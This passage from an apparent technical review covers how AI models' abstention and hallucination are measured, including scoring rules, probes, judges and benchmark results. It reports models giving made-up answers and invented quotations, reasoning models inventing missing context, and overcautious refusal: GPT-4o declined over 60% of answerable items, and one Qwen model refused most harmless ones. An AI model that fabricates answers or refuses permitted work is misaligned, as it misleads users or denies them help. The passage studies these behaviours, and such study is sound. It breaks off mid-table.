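On the factual questions, all 18 models scored higher for data uncertainty than for model uncertainty. Ren and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a flawed question but struggle to recognise their own limits. The last row suggests that the first half of that conclusion is too generous, since the best model scored only 78.2 and blaming every question would earn 66.7. The second half is better supported. By the formula, Qwen3-8B's score of 4.0 means it named its own limits on only 2–4% of the factual questions it failed. The pattern is less consistent in mathematics, where six of the 18 models scored higher for model uncertainty.

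One score can also change without the other. Ren and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for choosing the right label. Its score for model uncertainty in mathematics rose from 23.3 to 53.5, while its score for data uncertainty stayed at about 68.5.

This supports the objection only in part, because a model can abstain for the wrong reason. One question asks which joke somebody removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has an answer, but models that couldn't give it often called the question vague or unverifiable. UA-Bench counts this as an error, while a test of abstention would accept it, since the model didn't make up a joke. Low scores for model uncertainty therefore don't show how often models guess. The results also don't cover models released after 2025.

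### Answer confidence and answerability

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) looked for the two kinds of uncertainty inside models. Five open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters each answered a balanced sample of up to 300 SelfAware questions. Wagner sorted the questions into three groups: answerable ones the model got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

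Wagner measured the model's confidence in each answer by the probability it gave to the answer's words and by its uncertainty about the first word. Wagner also recorded the model's hidden states, which are its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. Simple classifiers called probes were then trained to predict from these states whether a question was answerable. The table shows the average scores for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, on a standardised scale.

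| Questions | Answer confidence | Answerability score from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Answer confidence was high when the model was right, but about equally low for wrong answers and unanswerable questions. The answerability score, by contrast, separated unanswerable questions from the rest but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

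Wagner measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random question from one group above a random question from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the five models, answer confidence scored 0.64–0.84 for correctness but only 0.54–0.67 for answerability. Probes of hidden states scored 0.97–0.99 for answerability. Separate probes trained to predict correctness scored 0.59–0.88. Hidden states therefore contain some information about both, so Wagner doesn't claim that the two signals are fully independent.

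These results do not settle the objection, because they show that the answerability signal exists but not that models use it when they decide whether to answer. A model that relied on the signal could decline nearly every unanswerable question and still give wrong answers to real ones. If a model instead decided from its confidence alone, it would treat unanswerable questions much like the real questions it gets wrong, and bait questions would be a good substitute for hard real ones.

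The signal is also weaker than it appears from the scores of 0.97–0.99. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ in topic and vocabulary from its answerable ones, and a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The word-based classifier fell to 0.59 on CREPE, and the trained probes fell to 0.69–0.73. Answer confidence scored 0.50–0.58, at or near chance, which means the models answered questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones.

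The result was different when Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented countries. The model's answer confidence alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. This small model was less confident about unfamiliar names but not about familiar things described wrongly, so a test using only invented names could miss much of its over-confident answering.

### Do invented things predict behaviour on rare real ones?

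If a model's behaviour on invented things predicts its behaviour on real things it barely knows, bait tests more than the ability to spot odd questions. Jung and Gonen checked whether it does by comparing PhantomBench's invented names with real ones. They called a real name rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, the collection they had used to filter the invented names, and common if it appeared at least 500 times.

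They asked eight models about the existence, meaning, date and place of technical terms and, separately, of named entities such as events. Across the 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rate for invented names correlated at 0.777 with the rate for rare names, but at only 0.306 with the rate for common ones. A general tendency to abstain would have raised both correlations, so it can't easily explain the difference.

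The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a similar name or asking for context. For the median model, 9% of the abstentions on invented names would have to change type to match the pattern for rare names, compared with 43% to match the pattern for common names.

This is fairly good evidence that bait measures more than the ability to spot odd questions. However, the 64 combinations come from only eight models, so they aren't independent. Seven of these are open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the eighth is Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models. The correlation also covers only abstention, so it doesn't show how often a model is right when it answers a question about a rare disease.

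Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, found a similar relationship with different questions. They gave 14 models 3,000 questions in four equal groups: invented things, events after the model's training data ended, obscure real facts, and values they had removed from a supplied document. They scored each model on each group, combining abstention, avoidance of false answers, and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

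| Groups compared | Correlation across 14 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented things and obscure real facts | 0.91 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Invented things and recent events | 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Invented things and values removed from a document | −0.14 | −0.55 to 0.31 |

Scores on questions about invented things were thus a good guide to scores on questions about obscure facts, at least for ranking models. Differences between model families may account for part of the correlation, since the four Claude models took the top four places overall. The automatic grader also undercounted cautious replies by about 14 percentage points compared with human reviewers, and its errors differed between families.

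The last row matters for open-book tests. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked tenth of 14 on invented things but first on removed values, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented things and eleventh on removed values. Recognising that a document lacks a number may well be a different skill from recognising a gap in one's own memory. However, the interval is wide, and the models differed least on the document questions, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The documents also had "[REDACTED]" in place of the missing value, a much more obvious clue than in the trial note, which doesn't mention withdrawals at all.

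Models can abstain more often on one kind of question than the other even when the correlation is high. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about fabricated artworks and research papers with questions about obscure real ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models abstained more often on the fabricated items. The paper attributes this to the few traces that obscure works leave in the training data, which make them seem familiar enough to answer questions about. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) likewise concludes that models recognise their limits less well in familiar contexts than with entirely new, synthetic entities. A low false-answer rate on invented names may therefore overstate how well a model handles obscure real facts.

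### Why a full test needs both kinds

An alternative is to ask questions that have answers but that the model is likely to get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses difficult factual questions generated from reliable sources, and its scoring penalises a wrong answer more than an abstention. Such questions are closer to what users ask, and a model can't do well on them just by noticing that a question looks odd. But unlike with unanswerable questions, a model can guess the right answer by luck, and the difficulty depends on what each model has learned.

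*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked models whether particular court cases existed. The models did well when all the cases were real, but a model could have done equally well by always answering "yes". When asked about fake cases, GPT-3.5 said that 66% of the Supreme Court cases, 80% of the appeals court cases and 97% of the district court cases existed. GPT-4's rates were 0%, 3% and 7%. Much of GPT-3.5's success on the real cases may therefore have come from a habit of saying "yes", which those cases alone couldn't have revealed.

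Bait alone has the opposite weakness. The table shows how often four imaginary models give a definite answer to each kind of question.

| Imaginary model | Refusal-bait questions | Real questions it can't answer | Real questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Spots only odd questions | 5% | 85% | 99% |
| Recognises its own limits | 5% | 10% | 97% |
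| Declines nearly everything | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The last three models have the same false-answer rate. We can identify the one that declines nearly everything by asking questions it can answer, but we can distinguish the other two only by asking real questions beyond their knowledge.

A tester can find those questions by telling the model that it must answer, asking each question several times in different wordings, and keeping the ones it never gets right. In a separate run, the tester lets the model abstain and counts how many of these questions it still answers. This selection only estimates what the model doesn't know, and it has to be repeated for each model. Refusal-bait questions need no such selection, so their false-answer rate doesn't depend on how well the tester has guessed what the model knows.

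### What a high false-answer rate shows

If the labels and grading are sound, a high false-answer rate shows that the model often gave definite answers without support on these questions and under these instructions. If the model also answered the matching answerable questions correctly, the rate shows that it failed to tell them from the unanswerable ones. Given the correlations above, a high rate on closed-book questions about invented things is also a reason to distrust the model's answers about obscure real things.

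The false-answer rate on questions with no supported answer doesn't measure how often the model's ordinary answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 40% of these test questions falsely, and 2% of its users' questions have no supported answer. If it behaves as it did in the test, false answers to such questions make up 0.8% of its replies. The figure would be far higher for a system whose users often ask about things missing from its documents.

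The rate at which a model makes up answers also depends on what the questions ask. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), four models answered questions about made-up entities, covering 15 relations between a thing and its attribute. Models made up answers more often when the relation was more "linear", meaning roughly that the same simple calculation leads from the model's internal representation of any subject to that of the matching answer. The correlation between linearity and false answers was 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. Two tests that use equally fictional names can therefore produce quite different rates if they ask about different relations.

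Instructions can matter even more. In the medical test described in *Jev in Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 unanswerable questions, but nobody had told it that some questions might have no answer. In an earlier study of the same questions, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of them with a basic prompt and for 44–52% with prompts that included this warning.

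A warning can also lower the false-answer rate without making the model better at telling the questions apart. Wagner tested Llama-3.1-8B on 120 CREPE questions with a false premise and 120 without one. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a false premise. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also objected to 57% of the sound questions.

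Wagner then used a probe of the model's hidden states to decide which questions should get the instruction, up to about a third of them. The model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same share of questions got the instruction at random. The hidden states evidently held some information about which premises were false, even though the model's ordinary replies showed no sign of it. A model with a high false-answer rate may therefore still have an internal signal that something is wrong with the question.

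## How are answers and refusals scored?

A grader sorts each reply by outcome. On an answerable item, a model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly or abstain unnecessarily. On a refusal-bait item, abstaining or correcting the premise is right, and giving a false answer is wrong. Policy refusals and unreadable replies need their own categories because they don't show how the model judged the evidence.

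### Four rates and an invented test

Most tests summarise the outcomes with some of these rates:

false-answer rate = false answers / refusal-bait items

unnecessary abstention rate = abstentions on answerable items / answerable items

abstention recall = abstentions on refusal-bait items / refusal-bait items

abstention precision = abstentions on refusal-bait items / all abstentions

If a model either answers or abstains on every bait item, its abstention recall is 1 minus its false-answer rate.

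A hypothetical closed-book test has 100 answerable questions and 100 bait questions. Three models with the same knowledge take it. Each would get 70 of the answerable questions right if it had to answer them all, and the models differ only in when they abstain.

| | Always answers | Always abstains | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Answerable: wrong | 30 | 0 | 15 |
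| Answerable: abstained | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Bait: false answer | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Bait: abstained | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| False-answer rate | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Unnecessary abstention rate | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Abstention precision | Undefined | 50% | 76% |
| Correct replies out of 200 | 70 | 100 | 140 |

Together, the false-answer rate and the unnecessary abstention rate identify both extreme models. Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on the mix of questions. With 20 bait items instead of 100, the selective model's precision would fall from 76% to 39% with no change in its behaviour. F1, which combines precision and recall, scores constant abstention too highly here, at 67% compared with 78% for the selective model.

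Whether an abstention is really "unnecessary" depends on whether the test is closed-book or open-book. Suppose the selective model would have answered 10 of the 25 questions it unnecessarily abstained on correctly and 15 incorrectly. In a closed-book test, a user would want it to abstain on those 15, but the rate counts those abstentions as faults. In an open-book test, the source contains the answer, so all 25 abstentions are failures to find or use it.

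### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The model that always answers gets 70 of the answerable items right, and the selective model gets 60. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy on these items would put the model that always answers first.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason why models still make things up. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

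expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

Whenever p is above zero, answering scores better on average than abstaining, even if the answer is a wild guess. This holds for any model, including one that can search the web, because a search sometimes finds nothing.

The paper separately explains where false statements come from. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will make up at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Developers could later train the model to say "I don't know" instead, but accuracy scores give them a reason not to.

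Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded replies as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fair answer with made-up details. They conclude that more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but its claimed effect on real models is harder to test. Benchmark scores influence which models and training methods developers choose, and nobody has tested what they would have chosen under different scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for one step in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers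 disagreed. This reduced errors for every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared about the accuracy ranking would have a reason to reject it. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite getting more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

### Setting a penalty for wrong answers

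One remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the tester sets t = L/(1 + L) and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which doesn't fit its formula.) A model that is 80% sure should answer at t = 0.75, because answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. It should abstain at t = 0.9, where answering would earn an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

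The next table applies these penalties to all 200 replies of each model in the invented test, counting false answers to bait as wrong.

| Threshold and penalty | Always answers | Always abstains | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0, no penalty | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| t = 0.5, 1 point | −60 | 0 | 25 |
| t = 0.75, 3 points | −320 | 0 | −45 |
| t = 0.9, 9 points | −1,100 | 0 | −255 |

A model scores above zero only if the fraction of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold t. The selective model gave 95 answers and got 63% of them right, which is enough for a positive score at t = 0.5 but not at t = 0.75. If it had been given the 0.75 threshold, it should have answered fewer questions.

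For this reason, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". If the penalty for errors is hidden, either a model that often abstains or one that often guesses can come first, depending on the size of the penalty. If the rule is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. The 2026 paper uses an equivalent scale, with 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The prompt can then give the threshold directly, as in "abstaining earns 75% credit", so the model doesn't have to work it out from a penalty.

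### Do models follow a stated rule?

An open rubric helps only if models act on it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether they do, using 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The main test had 1,000 answerable trivia questions. The prompt told the model that abstaining would earn t and that it should abstain if its probability of being correct was below t.

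At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. They lost between 0.23 and 1.08 points per question on the penalty scale. Moon then added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", and compared abstention rates on 500 of the questions.

| Average abstention rate, 12 model versions | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
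| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding a line that named the abstention reply changed the models' behaviour greatly, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Without that line, the models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. Someone who tested only at t = 0.75 with the line included could easily conclude that the models were following the rule.

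Four larger or different models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line, and their rates also rose by at most 3.4 percentage points. The limited room above 90% might explain the flat second row, but it doesn't explain these models' small rises.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it should never abstain at one threshold and then answer at a higher one. The 12 versions did this on 1% to 40% of questions, though the stated threshold itself may have changed how confident they were.

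In another experiment, the models did not have to judge their own confidence. Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Qwen3-14B, one of the larger models, reached 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points.

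An alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had the models answer every question, asked them whether each answer was correct, and converted their replies into probabilities using questions with known answers. A program then withheld any answer whose probability was below the threshold. At t = 0.5, the program let through answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. The method scored higher than the "I abstain" line for all 12 versions. But the conversion didn't always carry over to other questions. When Moon fitted it on one trivia dataset and applied it to another at t = 0.75, the method scored worse than always abstaining.

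These are small models by current standards. According to Moon, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than a model that always abstains. Stated rules therefore seem to work better on stronger models, but a tester should vary the threshold to check that the model responds to it.

### Know2Guess's reliability score

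A test with bait items can reward abstention directly instead of penalising errors. The Know2Guess benchmark, whose invented names and unsupported combinations appeared earlier, does this with a single score. Its prompt asks the model to declare whether it is answering, abstaining for lack of knowledge or refusing on policy grounds. Meng and colleagues use a program to sort replies into these three states and a fourth for replies it can't parse. Their reliability score is

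reliability = (right answers to answerable items + abstentions on bait items) / all items

Policy refusals and unparseable replies receive no points. This affects the scores of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which returned a policy refusal on 67% of the items, most of them harmless.

The test set has 867 answerable items and 213 bait items. The table shows counts calculated from the published rates for three models, along with counts for a hypothetical model that always abstains.

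| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 297 | 359 | 419 | 0 |
| Answerable: abstained | 312 | 1 | 49 | 867 |
| Bait: abstained | 213 | 24 | 197 | 213 |
| Reliability | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.570 | 0.197 |
| Abstention precision | 41% | 96% | 80% | 20% |

Qwen3-8B abstained on every bait question, but it also abstained on 36% of the answerable ones. Llama-3-8B almost never abstained on an answerable question and gave false answers to nearly 90% of the bait. Its 96% precision is misleading because it abstained only 25 times in the whole test. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest reliability of the nine models tested, and three models scored below 0.197, the score for always abstaining.

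This score weakens the incentive to guess without removing it. Suppose a model assigns probability b to a question being bait and probability p to its own answer being right. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns b, so the model should answer if p > b. About 20% of the test items are bait, so a model that can't distinguish bait from answerable questions should guess whenever p is above 20%. If it identifies a question as answerable, b is zero and any guess is worthwhile, as under right-or-wrong grading, because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing.

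Meng and colleagues also vary how much a correct abstention is worth, using a weight λ:

reliability(λ) = (right answers + λ × abstentions on bait) / (answerable items + λ × bait items)

Qwen3-8B scores 0.415, 0.472 and 0.520 with λ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. It ranks third at all three values, but lower in the table, Llama-3-8B ranks above the more cautious Qwen2.5-3B at 0.5 and below it at 1. Changing λ changes the credit for spotting bait, but wrong answers to answerable questions still receive no extra penalty.

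Meng and colleagues also prompt the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. They sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, measure the gap in each band between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The average gap was 42 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 57 for Llama-3-8B, so neither model's stated confidence was much use for deciding which answers to trust.

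Prompt wording had a large effect on Llama-3-8B. A shorter version of the instructions with the same choices and four-line format raised its abstention on bait from 11% to 73%. Its accuracy on answerable items fell only from 41% to 37%, and its reliability rose from 0.355 to 0.444. This gain was nearly as large as the original gap between Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5-3B scored almost the same with both prompts, so no single correction for wording would work for every model. A prompt that asked only for the best short answer lowered Llama-3-8B's score to 0.282, partly because it told the model to guess when uncertain.

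### The Refusal Index

If a prompt can change how often a model abstains, it would help to measure separately whether the model abstains on the right questions. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A value of 1 means the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means the two probabilities have no such relation.

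Measuring both probabilities directly would take many attempts per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes:

1. The model answers a set of questions and may abstain.
2. The model receives the questions on which it abstained again, and the prompt now demands an answer.

For the selective model's 100 answerable items, the two passes would give these counts:

| | Right when it answers | Wrong when it answers |
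|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 60 | 15 |
| Abstained in the first pass | 10 | 15 |

If the model had abstained at random, 7 or 8 of the 25 abstentions would have been on questions it gets wrong. The actual number is 15, so the model can partly distinguish the questions it gets wrong from the ones it gets right.

To turn the counts into a correlation, the method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to abstain and one for its tendency to err. Together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. The model abstains when the first score passes one cut-off and errs when the second passes another. A program finds the ρ that best fits the four counts and converts it into a rank correlation:

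Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Here ρ is about 0.59 and the index about 0.57.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, explained only about 24% of the differences in the models' index scores. A model's family was a better predictor of its score. The Claude models scored highest. They and most Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would predict, while all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower.

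The index was also fairly stable when the prompt changed. Pan and colleagues ran five models with four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. The standard deviation of the index across prompts was on average 9% of its mean, compared with 19–47% for accuracy, abstention rate and three scores that combine them. But for Gemma-3-12B, the index's standard deviation was 23% of its mean.

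The index ranks models less consistently than those results suggest. Its rankings across eight test settings scored 0.47 for agreement, compared with 0.87 for accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. Pan and colleagues respond that accuracy and the combined scores rank models consistently because some models know more or abstain more. After they statistically removed those two effects, the index scored 0.49 and the other measures scored 0.30–0.39, with 0.25 expected by chance. This supports the claim that the index measures something separate, but 0.49 is modest agreement. The researchers also warn that the index needs larger datasets than accuracy does.

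This method relies on a correlation with correctness, so it doesn't work on a test made up only of bait questions, where any answer is wrong. Pan and colleagues therefore mixed unanswerable questions with an equal number of answerable ones. Five models averaged 0.32 on this mixture and 0.48 on ordinary Wikipedia questions.

The false-answer rate is still needed alongside the index, because a model can rank questions well and still answer far too many of them. A developer might fix this by changing a prompt or a threshold. But if a model with an index near zero refused more often, it would lose right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

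### ResearchQA's refusal score

ResearchQA scores replies to its refusal-bait questions about scientific papers on "refusal correctness", a misleading name because a reply can get full marks without refusing. Imran and Solanky give a reply 1 point if the model declines entirely or if every passage it quotes appears in the paper, and 0 if any quotation is invented.

A wrong answer with genuine quotations can therefore earn full credit. Suppose the question about the trial note is "What did the placebo group receive?" A model replies "A sugar pill" and quotes "The trial enrolled 212 patients in Oslo". The note mentions no placebo group, but the quotation is exact, so the reply gets 1 point. Another model correctly explains that the note describes no placebo group, but misquotes the number of patients as 221, so it gets 0. The score measures whether models invent quotations when given a bad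 question, but it isn't 1 minus the false-answer rate.

Imran and Solanky ran eight models on a sample of 100 questions of all types. The last column of the table is inferred from the decimals in the scores. All five scores match whole numbers of successes out of 23, so the sample probably contained about 23 bait questions.

| Model | Refusal score | Inferred successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 | 0.870 | 20 of 23 |
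| GPT-5.4, GLM-4.7 | 0.783 | 18 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.739 | 17 of 23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.652 | 15 of 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.478 | 11 of 23 |

If the scores are based on 23 questions, each question counts for more than four percentage points, and only three questions separate the top-scoring models from the two Claude models. The 95% interval for 20 successes out of 23 is about 68% to 95%, which includes the scores of every model down to Claude Haiku 4.5. The gap between the top and the bottom is probably real, but the order in between could easily change with a different sample.

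Scores depended more on the metric than on the model. An earlier metric accepted only quotations from a prepared list of passages that refuted the question, so many correct replies failed because they quoted other genuine passages. When Imran and Solanky switched to accepting any genuine quotation, scores rose by about 65 percentage points across the models, although the models' behaviour hadn't changed. The old rule was too strict, but the new one doesn't check whether a quotation is relevant to the question. A better scheme would record separately whether the model gave a false answer and whether it invented a quotation.

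### How reliable are model judges?

Deciding whether a free-form reply abstains takes some interpretation. If the question is how many patients withdrew, "The note doesn't say, but 212 patients enrolled" is an abstention, even though it contains a number. Test builders usually use a model to judge this, and its mistakes affect the scores.

For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to decide whether each reply abstains. They had people label 300 replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, used half to choose and refine the judge, and tested it on the other half. Two larger judges did no better overall, so they kept the smallest.

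| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

In this table, recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge recognised, and precision is the share of its "abstention" verdicts that were right. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that it also mislabelled roughly 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. If it graded the selective model's 100 bait replies at these rates, it would recognise about 66 of the 80 abstentions and mislabel about 2 of the 20 false answers as abstentions, so the measured false-answer rate would be 32% instead of 20%. This error is tolerable when comparing models with very different rates, if the judge makes similar mistakes on each. That isn't guaranteed, because models word their abstentions differently. The grader that Şenol, Bernard and Liu used,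 for example, made different errors for different model families.

The judge's prompt also includes the item's label, which shows whether the model was supposed to abstain. The prompt includes a caution that the label may be wrong and an instruction to rely mainly on other information. Even so, the label may bias the judge towards the desired outcome when a reply is ambiguous, which would make models look better than they are. Leaving the label out would avoid this risk.

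Moon's results are more favourable to model judges. Moon labelled 300 replies without knowing which model wrote them, and a separate copy of Claude labelled them too. Their labels matched on 97.3% of the replies before they resolved the disagreements. Moon then compared the final labels with those from two model judges and a simple program, which looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence and otherwise searched for the right answer.

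| Agreement with the final labels | 240 random replies | 60 replies on which Qwen3-30B and the program disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Phrase-matching program | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The last column shows which grader to believe when they conflict, but not how often each errs in normal use, because its cases are deliberately difficult. Many replies were abstentions when read in full but didn't say so in their first sentence. These made up nearly all abstentions for three of the four model families, and the program counted almost none of them. Using the program instead of the model judge would have reversed two of the study's main statistical conclusions. Moon's judges probably had an easier task than Llama 3.1 8B, because short trivia questions leave less room for partial answers and caveats than AbstentionBench's 20 datasets do.

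Judges that rate quality on a scale have different problems. ResearchQA uses a Gemini model to rate factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and the averages for all eight models fell between 4.7 and 5.0. Two of the eight are also Gemini models, and judges may favour models from their own family. An earlier rating of how well the paper supported each answer was useless, because the judge wasn't given the paper and gave every model a perfect 5.

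Know2Guess requires models to declare in a fixed format whether they are answering or abstaining, so it mostly doesn't need a judge. If the decision line is missing, its program treats any non-empty reply as an attempted answer, so a badly formatted "I don't know" counts as an error. Meng and colleagues regraded everything with a more lenient program, and the reliability score changed for only one of the nine models. But a fixed format also reveals that abstaining is an option. In Moon's experiment, a line naming that option raised abstention from 4% to 54%, even with no scoring rule. Free-form replies are closer to ordinary use, but grading them requires a judge whose error rates the tester has measured on replies from the same models.

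## How do models behave on these tests?

In 2025, two large benchmarks found that leading models often gave definite answers to questions that had none, and that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Some newer models do much better, but results still depend heavily on the model and on how the test offers the option to abstain.

### Results from 2025

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, several versions of Meta's Llama 3, and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions about things nobody knows to nearly zero on MediQ, where medical questions lack details about the patient. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest averages, but no model led on every dataset. Within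 the Llama family, increasing size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed average recall.

More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining. They abstained more often on school mathematics problems whose context had been deleted, but less often on questions about facts that had changed since the models' training.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning, s1.1 32B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on, and they often made up the missing context. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. The study compared only two pairs of open models, so the 24% is a poor guide to how reasoning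 training affects others.

Models did similarly poorly on RefusalBench, where most items have a defect that removes the answer. Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova models. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of defect. With a single passage, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several passages, DeepSeek-R1 had the best, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. Some of this fall may be because the two sets had different mixes of defects.

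Claude 4 Sonnet's failures on the other 27% of the single-passage items may include refusals, because a refusal for the wrong reason also counts as a failure. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the items it should have declined, but its accuracy at naming the defect was 54.1%. It also refused over 60% of the items it should have answered. Those items have a mild defect that leaves the answer intact, and GPT-4o had answered the original questions correctly, so it was apparently declining at any sign of a defect, whether or not the defect affected the answer.

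### Deleting answers from multiple-choice tests

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made existing multiple-choice tests unanswerable without writing new questions. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions about one text into a single list. The model has to match each question to an option and may use each option only once.

Suppose one question about the trial note asks how many patients enrolled, with the options 212, 221, 122 and 21, and another asks for the city, with the options Oslo, Bergen, Turku and Malmö. All eight options go into one list, and the prompt tells the model to write "none" if an answer isn't there. If the researchers delete "212", the right reply to the first question is "none", but a careless reader could still pick "221". The note still gives the answer, so this tests whether a model notices that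 it is missing from the list.

The main test used QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles. Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of five questions at a time and deleted two of the five right answers. For comparison, they also asked the questions one at a time with the same answers deleted. One version of this comparison offered "none" as a reply only in the instructions, and the other listed "none of these" among the options of every question.

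| Model | False answers, pooled list | False answers, "none" in instructions | False answers, "none" printed as an option | Unnecessary abstention, pooled list | Unnecessary abstention, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
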